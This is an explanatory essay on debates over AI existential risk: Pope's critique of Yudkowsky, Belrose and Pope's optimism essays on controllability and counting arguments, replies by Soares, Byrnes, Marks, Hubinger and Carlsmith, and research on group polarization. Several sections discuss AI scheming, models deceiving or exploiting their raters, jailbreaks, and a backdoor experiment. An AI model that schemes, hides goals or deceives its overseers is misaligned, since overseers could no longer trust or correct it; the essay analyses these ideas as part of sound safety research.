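Pope objected that nobody could raise a child to care only about copying one strawberry, so a method that could give an AI such a narrow goal would have to differ from the only process known to produce human values. He also denied that an alignment method should work equally well for every goal. In deep learning, he argued, developers can instil a behaviour roughly as well as they can demonstrate it. They have huge numbers of examples of people behaving decently and following instructions, and practically none of anyone duplicating a strawberry. He saw this dependence on examples as an advantage, because a method that worked for any goal would also make it easy to build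 an AI obsessed with paperclips.

Pope himself would train an AI on broad aims, such as following instructions, doing science and not disrupting things, and then direct it towards copying the strawberry through many supervised steps of research. The commenter replied that Yudkowsky chose the strawberry because copying it takes new science, and that the question was whether an AI could do new science safely. There are also no examples of people preventing everyone on Earth from running a rogue AI without crippling the world's future.

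Yudkowsky's strawberry task is a fair test of whether an AI's good values will hold when it does something new, though a poor one of whether developers can give it those values in the first place. Pope's plan relies on people supervising each step, so it works only as long as they understand the steps.

### What evolution could and couldn't change

Pope spent the most effort on Yudkowsky's analogy between AI training and natural selection, which never made people want to spread their genes. He thought we could learn "roughly nothing" about the difficulty of alignment from the comparison, because it matches the wrong parts of the two processes. In a later addition to the post, he distinguished three levels of any learning system.

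| Level | In a person | In an AI | What changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for learning | Genome | Training code | Natural selection; programmers |
| What the system has learned | Connections in the brain | Parameters | Lifetime learning; gradient descent |
| Response to the moment | Brain activity | Activations | The current situation |

Natural selection can change how the brain learns and which experiences feel rewarding, but it can't correct a value in an adult's brain. Gradient descent directly changes the parameters that hold whatever values the AI has.

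The difference is easier to see in symbols. Write g for a genome, E for the surroundings in which a person grows up, and w for what the person's brain has learned by adulthood. Then

w = L(g, E)

where L stands for a lifetime of learning. Natural selection favours genomes whose owners leave more descendants, but it passes on only g, and w is lost when the person dies. Gradient descent repeatedly changes w itself:

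new w = w − α × ∇loss(w)

Here the loss measures the network's error, and α again scales each step.

Alignment researchers want to know how a trained AI will behave when its weights stay fixed but its inputs are new. When humans moved from the savannah to the city, each new generation grew up in the new environment and developed different brains from the same genes. Pope argued that two systems with different training usually differ more than one system does in two situations, so the analogy with human evolution makes AI look less predictable than it is.

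He added that ancestral humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not reward them for caring about it. He compared this to trying to land a plane at a particular airport when you can affect only the shape of the fuselage at take-off and don't know where the airport is. A language model, however, will presumably have a concept of human values while developers are still training it. That concept is only a precondition for sharing human values, because a model can know what people value without valuing it too.

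The commenter instead compared training to evolution, and what the model works out while reading a prompt to a person's life. The commenter argued that a language model also has two timescales, a long period of training and then a short "lifetime" in which it reads and responds to a prompt. The commenter also thought some of evolution's weaknesses applied to developers, who train models to predict text although they want useful answers.

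Another participant pointed out that a capable AI will eventually leave its curated data and learn from the world. Its makers will then have chosen the mechanism that assigns rewards but not the individual rewards, and the same was true of evolution. Someone replied that engineers could avoid this by not letting the AI learn during deployment. They could record the unexpected situations it meets, add them to a simulator and retrain it in batches under their own control. That would preserve Pope's distinction, if companies were willing to give up the convenience of a system that learns as it works.

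Other LessWrong members disputed the premise that humans had failed by evolution's standard. One noted that there are about eight billion people and only a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, which looks like an enormous success for human genes. Critics answered that selection acts on genes, not species, and that birth rates in rich countries have fallen below replacement.

### Who rewarded the ice cream?

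Yudkowsky's other example of training gone wrong was ice cream. He said that people evolved to want honey, fruit and cooked gazelle, and then invented a food that suits their taste buds better than anything their ancestors could eat.

Pope broke the ice cream story into steps. Ancestors who ate sugar, salt and fat had more children, so humans evolved brains that find those foods rewarding. When a modern person eats ice cream, their reward circuits fire and they become more likely to eat it again. The person was rewarded for eating ice cream and learned to eat ice cream, so nothing generalised strangely. As far as Pope could tell, the lesson for alignment was "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions".

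Pope added that this wouldn't be easy, because developers often use a learned reward function without knowing its exact shape. One commenter was still incredulous at the advice and asked whether Pope was proposing to "use the true reward function" and so avoid misaligned AI. Evolution couldn't have selected against eating ice cream, because ice cream didn't exist. If the rules "seek nourishing food" and "seek sweet, fatty food" agree about everything in the ancestral diet, someone trying to teach the first using only examples from that diet can't rule out the second.

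Pope said he was only denying that ice cream illustrated the danger, not proposing a solution. An AI can behave badly because developers rewarded the behavior, or for some other reason, such as having behaved well in training while planning to do otherwise later. Pope put people's taste for ice cream in the first group and nearly all the scenarios worth worrying about in the second. An AI that learned a bad habit the way people learned to like ice cream would show it during training, when developers could see it.

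The commenter agreed that an agent which does what it was rewarded for has no inner alignment problem. But it may still have an outer one, since developers in a hurry will reward things they don't want. I think Pope is right on the narrower point about the example. But an AI that learned to exploit its raters' mistakes, another danger that "AGI Ruin" describes, would be behaving just as Pope's account predicts. His advice helps only if the raters can recognise the bad action.

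### Is alignment like computer security?

Yudkowsky wanted researchers to think like hackers, always looking for the flaw that will let an attacker in. Pope thought computer security was the wrong field to copy, because machine learning systems can withstand changes that would be disastrous in other fields. Engineers can swap neighbouring layers of a language model and lose little performance. Doubling the model's size usually improves it, whereas randomly doubling the size of a rocket's fuel tanks would probably blow up the rocket.

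Pope also argued that the training process isn't an opponent. A defence that stops 99% of new attacks soon stops almost none, because attackers adapt. But if a training method produces good values 99% of the time, gradient descent won't adapt to get round it. The commenter found this frustrating, because the field is called artificial intelligence and the AI itself may be the opponent. Pope agreed that a misaligned AI would be an opponent, but said researchers should aim never to create one. The commenter answered that most training set-ups will fail to achieve this, so researchers still need to be suspicious when choosing one.

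A 99% success rate is also less comforting when a single failure could be fatal. If developers trained 100 powerful systems and each had an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure would be about 63%. Pope anticipated part of this objection and suggested training several models and having them check one another. That would help much less if the models shared the same fault than if they failed in different ways.

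Yudkowsky had also said that experts prove themselves by breaking things. Pope replied that in alignment people can't agree on what counts as broken. For example, in 2001 the researcher Bill Hibbard suggested building machines that recognise human happiness and learn from it as a reward. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine would fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. Pope doubted that Hibbard's plan would work, but he didn't think this objection refuted it. The objection assumes that a trained AI will try to maximise its reward signal, which he and Turner had denied.

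Pope was also unimpressed by Yudkowsky's sense of which research is hard. Yudkowsky had once assumed that GANs, a way of training networks to generate images, couldn't have worked on the first try. Their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, said they had, in less than a day. The commenter counted this against Yudkowsky, but had heard that many people tried similar ideas and failed before Goodfellow succeeded.

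### What Yudkowsky wrote back

Yudkowsky replied under the post that it was "kinda long", and asked Pope for the strongest part so he could judge whether the rest would hold up. He was also surprised that anyone would respond to an unscripted podcast for beginners, and suggested responding to an item from "AGI Ruin" instead. Pope had done so seven months earlier, in a post disputing the list's sixteenth item, which was about evolution. That post had received less than a twentieth as many comments as the new one got in a day.

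Pope invited Yudkowsky to answer either his objection about self-improvement, where he was surest Yudkowsky was wrong, or his objection about evolution, where he most wanted a reply. Yudkowsky chose self-improvement. He had said on the podcast that current AI doesn't get smarter as you run it, and Pope had replied that models plainly improve during training. Yudkowsky wrote that Pope had "completely misunderstood" him. He said he had meant that GPT-4 learns nothing lasting from a conversation, whereas people learn throughout their lives.

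Pope accepted the correction and added it to his post, but he thought the corrected argument failed too. Developers separate learning from use for convenience, he argued. DeepMind could have made its Go program update itself after every move, and OpenAI could let a model learn from each conversation, though this would cost more and let users feed it bad data. Researchers had already built systems that learn continuously, and those systems didn't need much less data than ordinary ones. He therefore saw no reason to expect that adding continuous learning would cause a sudden jump in ability.

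In that exchange Yudkowsky didn't respond to Pope's arguments about evolution, ice cream, mind space, the strawberry or computer security. The best published defences of his claims against the March post therefore came from other people. Readers disagreed about whether he owed Pope a fuller reply.

### Culture and the human leap

In April, Pope (2023) responded to Soares in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. Soares had used the same analogy to predict that an AI's abilities would suddenly outrun its good behaviour. Pope argued that humans leapt ahead of other animals for a reason that doesn't apply to AI (under the heading *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*).

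Most of what an animal learns dies with it, so its species improves mainly through slow changes in its genes. Humans began to pass on a growing share of their knowledge through culture. Pope estimated that a brain making two small updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes a single step. Even if only one ten-thousandth of that learning survives in the culture, culture still moves about 100,000 times as fast as evolution. On his account, this speedup came from keeping some of the learning that used to be lost, and the brain needed no sudden improvement.

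AI developers don't waste learning on this scale. They put most of their computing power into one large training run instead of starting millions of small ones and deleting the results. They usually train each new model from scratch, but each also uses far more computing power than the last. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, recovering all the computing power used on earlier models would add only about 11% to what the newest one uses.

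Pope wrote that a developer could repeat the human leap only by building a learner inside another learner, giving the inner one billions of times more resources, and then leaving it unsupervised. He compared evolution to a car company run by insane space clowns, whose cars explode because the clowns use landmines as hubcaps, and argued that other carmakers have nothing to learn from its safety record.

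Pope still thought AI might advance very fast if AIs started doing AI research or gathered their own new data much more quickly than human scientists do. He expected either change to be less abrupt than the human leap and easier to study beforehand. He listed eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in AI ability, and expected no technique to conflict catastrophically with any advance, though he urged researchers to test random pairs. He was more nervous about AIs that choose their own training data, because repeated rounds of this could shift them away from human values.

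Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, awarded the essay one of two $50,000 first prizes in its 2023 contest for work on AI risk. The other went to an essay arguing that financial markets did not expect powerful AI within 30 years, according to *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. The prize doesn't show that the funder had come to agree with Pope, because the judges were looking for the best challenges to their own opinions. A member of staff said afterwards that the winning entries hadn't changed those opinions very much.

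### Can the human case be no evidence at all?

The prize prompted Zvi Mowshowitz to write a rebuttal. He thought "no evidence" had to be wrong. He argued that if civilisation had taken millions of years to develop and people had turned out to care mainly about spreading their genes, everyone would be reassured about AI, so the opposite history should be at least somewhat worrying.

Pope answered that an observation supports a theory only if it is more likely when the theory is true than when it is false. Soares's theory is that learning systems have a general tendency to make sudden leaps. If that is true, the human leap was almost certain, but Pope thought culture made it almost certain even if the theory is false, so in his view the leap can't help show whether the theory is right. He considered Mowshowitz's alternative history practically impossible.

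This reasoning is sound if Pope is right about culture, but he has to be nearly certain that he is. Suppose someone thinks the human leap had an 80% chance of happening without any general tendency, and a 100% chance with one. The leap then multiplies the odds of a general tendency by 1.25, which would raise a 50% belief to about 56%. The leap is therefore some evidence for a general tendency, but far too little to support Soares's confidence.

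Another critic doubted that anyone understands the human leap well enough to be so sure. Many animals already teach their young or learn by imitation, and in parts of the monkey brain about 10% of neurons respond both when the animal acts and when it sees another do the same. If passing on knowledge was so valuable and animals already had the means, the critic found it odd that evolution left the opportunity unused for so long. The critic suggested that the change might have depended on a particular discovery, such as symbolic language, which would make sudden jumps more plausible. Pope replied that animals were already passing on as much as their channels could carry. A fixed capacity gives each generation the same head start, while human culture could keep growing and so changed the rate of progress itself. A reader of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum asked why, in that case, another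 great jump came much later, once enough modern humans were living together.

The same critic thought AI might also have an unused opportunity to learn from its users. GPT-4 forgets anything new you explain to it once you start another conversation. Pope had given practical reasons for this in his answer to Yudkowsky, but they don't show how much a system would gain if it could remember everything that millions of users taught it.

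Mowshowitz conceded in a later exchange that he had misread parts of the essay, but he kept his main objection. AIs that take over AI research might speed it up enormously, and he thought this would be "a sharp enough left turn" whatever had happened to early humans. Pope replied that a sharp left turn, as Soares meant it, also requires the AI's alignment to fail. Mowshowitz expected it to fail because a large enough gain in ability would defeat every known alignment technique. Pope expected most techniques to keep working, as they had through the advances he listed.

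## Why did Belrose and Pope say AI is easy to control, and who disagreed?

In his March 2023 post Pope argued only that Yudkowsky hadn't proved his case. His own estimate of the chance of doom that month was around 5%. Late that year he made a much stronger claim with Nora Belrose, who led research on the inner workings of neural networks at EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds open language models. In "AI is easy to control", an essay on their new website AI Optimism, they estimated the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, which they called "a tail risk worth considering".

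Replies came within days. Byrnes posted *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023) on 1 December. He welcomed the essay as a serious contribution and explained why he was much more pessimistic. Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, added his own notes underneath. Soares wrote *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023) after skimming the essay, and ended with "Overall take: unimpressed."

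Belrose's phrase "Optimist community" also caused an argument. She said that by optimism she and Pope meant the belief that alignment is easy, along with a few ethical and political values. One LessWrong member asked her not to invent a tribe, since most people who had thought about AI risk didn't see themselves as belonging to an optimist or a pessimist camp. Another member disliked the name too, but accused the first of "playing dumb", saying that the existing communities were plainly pessimistic and the name was a reaction to that. The first member denied this and quoted several hopeful researchers, including Christiano and Shah. The same member added that some of Pope's and Belrose's arguments had made some of the member's acquaintances more hopeful.

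### What a developer can do that a parent can't

Belrose and Pope argued that if the crude methods used to raise children work fairly well, the more precise methods used to train AIs should work better. Parents can't see or edit the connections in a child's brain. They rely on role models, rewards and punishments, and the child may rebel and do the opposite, but most people still turn out reasonably kind. A developer can read all the numbers, called weights, in an AI's network and adjust them directly by gradient descent. Belrose and Pope therefore called an AI a "white box" and a brain a "black box".

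Belrose and Pope listed other advantages that developers have. Developers choose everything an AI sees, and can put it in simulated situations to see what it does. They can repeat a test as often as they like, wiping the AI's memory each time so that it can't adapt to them. They also decide what to reward, while parents have to work with a child's inborn drives. Belrose and Pope thought that even a secret plot would be hard to sustain. An AI planning to kill its makers would be using part of its network for the plan, and gradient descent would tend to repurpose that part to improve the AI's performance.

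Belrose and Pope even counted jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) in their favour, because they saw them as one more way for people to control an AI. Marks didn't follow this reasoning. If a company wants its model never to say anything racist, and a user gets it to do so with a little effort, the user has controlled the model but the company has failed to.

### Having the weights is not understanding them

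Soares agreed that access to the weights is a reason for hope, but he saw a "huge gap" between having them and understanding them. Byrnes gave the example of an airliner that tends to pitch to the left in thin air. Its designers can probably find out why fairly quickly, whereas a satisfying explanation of why a language model answers "apple" where one might expect "banana" could take decades. A commenter thought researchers might find one in less than ten years.

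Soares also expected that people who began to understand a network would notice waste in its design and learn how to make AI more capable before they learned how to align it. Somebody would then have to hold back the more capable designs while the safety work caught up. He returned to the problem of having only one try. He argued that any first theory of how an AI thinks would be unreliable in new conditions, just as Newton's mechanics passed every test for a long time and then failed at very high energies.

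Pope told Soares that he had "completely misunderstood" the point about white boxes. Pope wrote that the point had almost nothing to do with understanding networks, because people can use gradient descent to adjust a network without understanding how it works.

This is a good answer to Soares, but the difficulty then lies in the score that gradient descent uses. A developer who can't tell what a network is thinking has to score its behaviour. Marks feared, as Yudkowsky had in "AGI Ruin", that an AI would learn to deceive the people who score it. If the reward favours looking good over being good, more precise optimisation will produce the wrong result more reliably.

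Marks thought this problem could appear suddenly. Training can't reward a model for tricking its overseers until the model can do it well, and a model can't come to value the press of a thumbs-up button until it knows the button exists. Once it knows, "the button was pressed" and "the human was happy" may fit all its past rewards equally well, and Marks saw no obvious reason it would learn to care about the human. A developer could therefore test a series of weaker models, find nothing wrong, and still find the problem in the next one.

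### Will today's evidence carry over?

Byrnes mainly objected that Belrose and Pope used facts about language models as evidence about all future AI. He expected the most powerful systems to work more like brains, and to keep changing their own weights as they think. A person lying in bed can learn something new about string theory just by thinking. If an AI can do this, controlling what it sees gives its developers much less control over what it learns. Their repeatable tests would also be less useful, because even reading the morning newspaper would slightly change the AI they had tested.

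Byrnes doubted the argument about secret plots for the same reason. People can keep a secret desire for years without acting on it, and their brains don't necessarily erase it. He guessed that the brain's way of adjusting desires is much cruder than gradient descent, and that a brain-like AI would have to use something similar. He asked Belrose and Pope to state that their essay wouldn't apply if powerful AI turned out to be very different from a language model. He wrote that some people were already trying to build such systems and were reading the essay as reassurance.

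Belrose "flatly" denied that the arguments depended on language models. She thought they held wherever developers could adjust a network directly, and that developers could let an AI learn for a while in various settings and see what happened. She conceded that continuous learning is less stable, but saw no reason why the instability should harm an AI's alignment more than its abilities. A commenter agreed with her, writing that someone who had studied him closely for a year could still predict him fairly well after he had read the newspaper.

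Byrnes replied that people's values can change over years, even if they don't change over short periods, and that employers would want AIs that learn for years. He imagined that companies could order a clone of any worker. They wouldn't find an existing expert for every unusual combination of tasks, so many would order a capable generalist and let the clone learn on the job. Belrose's tests would help with such an AI, but it might spend years in situations no one had thought to simulate.

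Marks was willing to assume that future AIs would be language models, but he worried about how capable they would become. He too was "very optimistic" about AIs not much smarter than the smartest people. He feared systems far beyond that level that behave well in the laboratory and are then deployed in the world, where they interact mostly with one another and people can't easily monitor them.

Belrose and Pope wrote that each generation of controllable AIs can help people control the next, and that this can continue "even to very high levels of capability". Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research, thought this would work if each generation really was aligned, but might not if people had merely contained it. If every AI smarter than humans were a schemer that did useful work under safeguards but betrayed people as soon as its tasks became too hard for them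 to check, the safeguards would hold for several generations and then fail. Marks called this probably his biggest disagreement with Belrose and Pope, and didn't think a risk below 1% was justified without a concrete plan for handing control from one generation to the next. Ten handovers, each with a 0.1% chance of disaster, would add up to a risk of about 1%.

### Do simple values make alignment easy?

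Belrose and Pope also argued that human values are simple enough for an AI to learn early. Soares thought they were confusing knowing what people want with caring about it, and he called getting an AI to care "the hard bit".

He imagined an AI that had learned to think exactly like the mathematician John von Neumann. It might use that way of thinking to notice that it wasn't human, that strange creatures wanted to use it, and that it should find out what it really wanted before helping them. Von Neumann might well reason the same way in its place. The AI would have copied his thoughts perfectly without sharing the motives that made them safe.

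Pope answered that he and Belrose hadn't confused knowing human values with caring about them. They had claimed that human values are easy to connect to decisions as well as easy to learn, so an AI would become aligned before it could destroy civilisation. This claim is coherent and more interesting than Soares allowed. But it needs evidence about which concepts guide an AI's decisions. Simplicity isn't enough to show that human values would, because Marks's thumbs-up button is also a simple concept.

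Byrnes objected to the comparison with children because children have the inborn drives he had stressed in the debate over shard theory. He thought parents deserve about as much credit for their children's kindness as for their children's four-chambered hearts. He guessed that the drives behind compassion would fill only a few hundred lines of rough code, but nobody knows what that code is. RLHF doesn't recover it, because raters supply the preferences of adults. An adult's sense of humour, for example, is very different from whatever inborn reaction makes a baby laugh. A commenter replied that simplicity still helps, since researchers who can experiment freely on AIs will find a simple mechanism sooner than a complicated one.

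Marks suspected that upbringing matters, but that AIs working mostly with other AIs might learn to care about AIs rather than people. People learn to care about each other because they grow up among others about as capable as themselves and need their cooperation.

### An easy solution that people might not use

Byrnes would have remained pessimistic even if Belrose and Pope were right. Someone who knows how to build an obedient AI can still build one that desperately wants to win a war or make money, because that looks like the quickest way to do either. Others may think it wrong to create minds that exist only to serve, or may just want to see what happens. He expected the world to end up with some closely supervised AIs and some ruthless ones, and thought the outcome would then depend on regulation and on whether attack is easier than defence. He allowed that reasonable people could disagree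 about that outcome, but he didn't think anyone who considered it carefully could put the chance of an AI takeover as low as 1%.

Belrose and Pope wrote mostly about the technical problem, and their case for optimism about it is much stronger than their case for the 1% estimate. That estimate also depends on nearly everyone who can build a powerful AI choosing the methods that work.

### The counting argument for scheming

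Belrose and Pope returned to the technical problem in February 2024 with *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They disputed a common argument for expecting scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had described the argument in a report on scheming.

The argument is that an AI that does well in training because it wants roughly what its developers want must have a fairly specific goal, while a schemer can want almost anything. Whatever a schemer wants, its best policy is to give the right answers until it is free to act. There are therefore many more possible schemers than honest systems, so training will probably produce a schemer unless it somehow favours the honest ones.

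Belrose and Pope replied that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn anything. Suppose a network answers yes or no to each of 1,024 possible inputs, and developers train it on the right answers for 512 of them. It could answer the other 512 in any combination, so 2^512 different functions fit the training data perfectly. Only one of those functions is right about every input, and more than 99% of them get between 44% and 56% of the new inputs right, which is about as good as tossing a coin. If the counting argument were sound, the network would almost certainly overfit, meaning that it would memorise the training examples and do badly on new ones. But when the inputs follow a pattern, real networks often find it.

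Their own example was an experiment in which a network trained on 992 of the 100 million possible sums of two four-digit numbers did well on sums it hadn't seen. Larger networks can represent even more functions that fit the training data but fail elsewhere, yet they usually generalise better. Tom Goldstein and colleagues produced networks that fail in this way by rewarding a network for failing on a separate set of examples. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on their training data and no better than chance elsewhere. Many of them had weights quite close to those of a good network, but ordinary training did not produce them.

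### Why counting goes wrong

Belrose and Pope blamed the principle of indifference, the rule that someone with no reason to favour any outcome should consider all of them equally likely. It works for dice because manufacturers make them so that each face is equally likely to come up. In other cases, the probabilities depend on how one divides up the possibilities.

*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. Suppose a triangle with equal sides sits inside a circle, with its corners on the edge, and someone draws a straight line across the circle at random. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if you pick its two ends at random on the edge, 1/2 if you pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if you pick the line's midpoint at random from the whole disc. Each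 method makes a different set of possibilities equally likely, and nobody can say which answer is correct without knowing how the line was drawn.

Belrose and Pope also doubted that an AI has a separate "goal slot" that could hold any goal at all. They thought that saying a system has a goal is a convenient way to summarise its behaviour. They imagined a hospital program that asks a language model for many plans for an operation and picks the one that a second program rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. If it compared more and more plans, they expected it to find silly ones that fooled the second program, such as cleaning the operating room for ever and never operating, rather than to start blackmailing the management. Carlsmith thought their view of goals went too far. He wrote that when he buys a ticket to New York, the goal in his mind of going there is part of the explanation.

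The hospital example shows that searching hard for a high score doesn't automatically create a schemer. But the program in that example can't plan or understand its own situation, while the usual argument for scheming is about an AI that can do both.

At the end of the essay, Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming would arise on its own at "perhaps 0.1% or less".

### What should one count?

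Evan Hubinger, who had moved from MIRI to Anthropic, was the sharpest critic. He accepted that some people make the argument Belrose and Pope attacked, but told them "you're definitely not rebutting my position". They had counted functions, which are complete lists of answers, but he thought they should count the ways of producing those answers.

Suppose the right answer for each of the 1,024 inputs is "yes" if the number is even and "no" if it is odd. If each bit of a computer program is chosen by a coin toss, any particular program of n bits has a probability of 2^−n. If the even-number rule takes 40 bits to write, its probability is 2^−40. A program that memorises an arbitrary list needs a bit for every answer, or 1,024 bits. There are 2^512 lists that fit the training data, with a combined probability of only about 2^512 × 2^−1024 = 2^−512, ignoring the few that follow another short rule.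 The simple rule is 2^472 times as likely as all the memorised lists combined. Counting this way makes a network that generalises more likely, so the comparison with overfitting no longer refutes the method.

This doesn't yet show that schemers are likely, because scheming needs machinery of its own. Suppose that machinery takes s extra bits to describe, and the intended goal takes h. A schemer can have any goal, so no extra bits are needed to specify one. Schemers as a group are then about 2^(h−s) times as likely as honest systems. If h is 30 and s is 20, they are about a thousand times as likely, and swapping the numbers makes them about a thousand times less likely. No one has measured h or s in a real network. Carlsmith suspected that the extra thinking a schemer has to do matters more than the simplicity of its goal, which would make s larger than h. Byrnes argued in a later comment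 that an AI powerful enough to worry about can already plan and deceive, so scheming would require little extra machinery.

Belrose objected to the whole exercise because gradient descent adjusts the weights of a network of fixed size rather than choosing among programs of different lengths. Hubinger agreed that settings of the weights would be the right thing to count, but said it is very hard to connect them to something like deception. Turner told Hubinger that a draft of the essay had included the same criticism, that both counting arguments relied on counting functions instead of settings of the weights. Hubinger said he would be "much happier with that". Their positions were closer than their tone suggested, though Turner was frustrated to hear that a valid version of the argument existed when nobody could give him a link to it.

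Belrose and Pope had some justification for attacking the simpler version. In a talk on scheming, Hubinger had argued that there is essentially one model with exactly its makers' goals, and a huge number that behave well for reasons of their own. Hubinger replied that a talk is bound to be informal. He also said that he now trusted experiments more, and cited one in which his team had given models a hidden bad behaviour that safety training failed to remove. Turner answered that the team had put the behaviour there on purpose, so the experiment was little evidence of whether it would arise by itself.

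Carlsmith hadn't relied on the simple version either. His report distinguished the "strict" argument, which goes straight from numbers to probabilities, from a "hazy" one he preferred. The hazy argument is that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone finds evidence against it.

In his reply under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Carlsmith defended this with the example of Bob, who ate out on Saturday in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If you know nothing about Bob's tastes, you should give a good deal of weight to the possibility that he ate Chinese food. Now suppose you learn that Bob recently went golfing, although the city has far more cinemas than golf courses. Counting venues would have led you to the wrong guess about that, but you still know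 nothing about what he likes to eat. Carlsmith thought the facts about overfitting were similar. He thought they were some evidence about what training favours, but that to rule out scheming, Belrose and Pope would have to show that training disfavours schemers in particular.

### What survives

The strict counting argument fails because anyone who says that most goals are bad, and that training will therefore probably produce a bad one, has to explain why the same reasoning fails for image recognition and arithmetic. Carlsmith called the essay valuable and said that if all the arguments for scheming turned out to be bogus, that would be very good news.

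The figure of 0.1% doesn't follow, however, because refuting an argument for scheming only removes a reason to expect it, and an estimate that low also requires reasons to expect something else. To reach 0.1%, someone who began at 10% would need evidence about 111 times as likely in a world without scheming as in a world with it. Belrose and Pope gave a few such reasons, but only briefly, and promised to say more in a later post. One was that networks prefer functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change, while a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to a subtle cue. Carlsmith also pointed out that they had left out two arguments in his report about the path that training takes. One was that a model might pick up a stray goal early on and start scheming to protect it.

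The parallel between scheming and overfitting is also weaker because an overfitted network fails on new examples, while a schemer passes, since it understands the task and wants to be trusted. A LessWrong member who defended Belrose and Pope gave the example of a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right because the coin it was supposed to collect was always there. When its trainers moved the coin in a few percent of the training games, the agent learned to go for the coin. Byrnes answered that this agent was far too simple to scheme, and that adding examples may not help with an AI that can scheme, because every goal is then compatible with every training example. The member had earlier given the essay "a very grudging +9" in a review, and lowered the score to +1 after reading Byrnes's objection.

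*Counting arguments in AI safety* takes a position between the two sides. In the discussion below it, the writer accepted that counting gives some evidence, but less the further the count is from how people actually train an AI. A critic thought that, among all possible weight settings for an enormous network, only a vanishingly small share of the superintelligent ones would be friendly. The writer replied that only a tiny share of all possible DNA for animals as clever as a mouse would produce legs, yet evolution produces legs all the time. Nobody yet knows whether training selects for harmlessness as dependably as evolution selects for legs.

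## How can group polarization be told apart from people responding to the same evidence?

Belrose, Pope and their critics argued about whether catastrophe was likely. It is a separate question why so many people on LessWrong thought so, and the answer affects how much weight an outsider should give to their agreement. Their agreement means little if they talked one another into a view more extreme than their evidence supported, but much more if they each weighed good arguments and watched AI improve. These explanations are hard to tell apart because both predict that a group that spends months discussing a danger will end up more worried and more united.

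### What happens in the experiments

In *The Law of Group Polarization* (1999), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes a 1961 experiment that changed the common assumption that committees were more cautious than their members. James Stoner, a student at MIT, gave male management students twelve problems, such as how sound a new company would have to be before somebody should leave a secure job to join it. They answered alone, agreed on an answer in a group, and then answered alone again. Twelve of the thirteen groups became more willing to take risks. In the private answers afterwards, 39% had moved towards risk, 16% towards caution, and 45% had not changed.

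Taiwanese groups later became more cautious on many of the same questions. Researchers reconciled the results by noticing that discussion usually moved people further in the direction they already leaned.

In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni tested this on political attitudes. Their subjects were 140 secondary-school boys, according to Simply Psychology's *Group Polarization in Psychology*. The boys rated statements about Charles de Gaulle, then the French president, and about Americans on a scale from −3 to +3. *Group-Induced Extremization*, by Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude, reports that after discussion the average rating rose from 0.90 to 1.18 for de Gaulle and fell from −0.61 to −1.09 for Americans. Both shifts persisted when the boys answered alone again.

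A year later, David Myers and George Bishop grouped people with similar racial attitudes for discussion. On a scale from −9 to +9, the more prejudiced groups moved from −1.10 to −3.01 and the less prejudiced groups from 2.94 to 3.41. People who answered twice without discussion did not change.

*Interbrain Synchrony Mitigates Extremism Within Echo Chambers*, a more recent paper, also finds that the starting mix of opinions matters. In its experiment, extremism rose by 0.186 on the researchers' measure when members began with similar views and fell by 0.19 when they began with different ones, a medium-sized effect by the usual standards.

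Sunstein also describes an experiment that resembles an internet forum. Psychology students discussed subjects such as nuclear power, some face to face and others on computers in separate rooms. The experimenters reminded some of the students that they belonged to a group. Opinions polarized most among students in separate rooms who had been reminded, and least among those in separate rooms who had not. LessWrong has many pseudonymous members and a strong identity, so it looks like the group that polarized most. But its members write long arguments over several years, whereas most of these experiments involved one short discussion.

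### Why discussion moves people

One explanation for group polarization is that members of a like-minded group hear mostly arguments for the side they already favour. If five people lean towards a view, and each has two reasons the others haven't thought of, they can all leave the discussion with ten reasons and hardly any objections.

Another explanation is that people compare themselves with others. Someone who likes to think of themselves as bolder than average may find that the rest of the group is just as bold, and become bolder to stay above average. On a forum where members admire people for facing unpleasant facts, someone could raise their p(doom) for the same reason.

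Learning what others think, without hearing their reasons, produces about half the shift towards risk that a full discussion does. This seems to favour the comparison theory, though not decisively, because other people's opinions are also information. *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* argues that arguments alone can explain the effect. Sunstein, drawing on a 1986 review by the psychologist Daniel Isenberg, reported "massive support" for both explanations. Repetition seems to matter too. Brauer et al. (1995) found that people's attitudes became more extreme as they kept stating them, especially when group members took up one another's arguments.

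Friendly groups polarize more than unfriendly ones, and the people with the most extreme views tend to be the most confident, which makes them more persuasive. Some positions are also easier to argue for. When mock juries set damages against companies, discussion raised even the low awards, apparently because arguments for a higher award, such as "we need to send a signal", are stronger in a jury room than arguments for a lower one. Arguments about extinction might have a similar advantage, although these experiments didn't test that.

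### Sensible people also become more extreme

None of this shows that the group has made a mistake. Glaeser and Sunstein (2007), in *Extremism and Social Learning*, give an example in which three people estimate an unknown number that is usually close to 0. Each has one unreliable clue, and the clues are 0, 1 and 2. With the amount of error that Glaeser and Sunstein assume, the best estimate is

estimate = (sum of the clues) / (4 + number of clues)

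Working alone, the three people should say 0, 0.2 and 0.4. If they share their clues, they should all say 3/7, or about 0.43. They now agree on an answer more extreme than any of them gave alone, but everyone has reasoned correctly, because three clues that point the same way deserve more trust than one.

The clues have to be independent, though. Suppose all three people got a clue of 1 from the same newspaper. They have only one clue between them, so the right estimate is 1/5, or 0.2. If they treat it as three clues, they will again say 0.43. Glaeser and Sunstein call people who make this mistake "Credulous Bayesians". They proved that such people's views become more extreme and less accurate while their confidence grows, and that under some conditions a larger group does worse than a smaller one.

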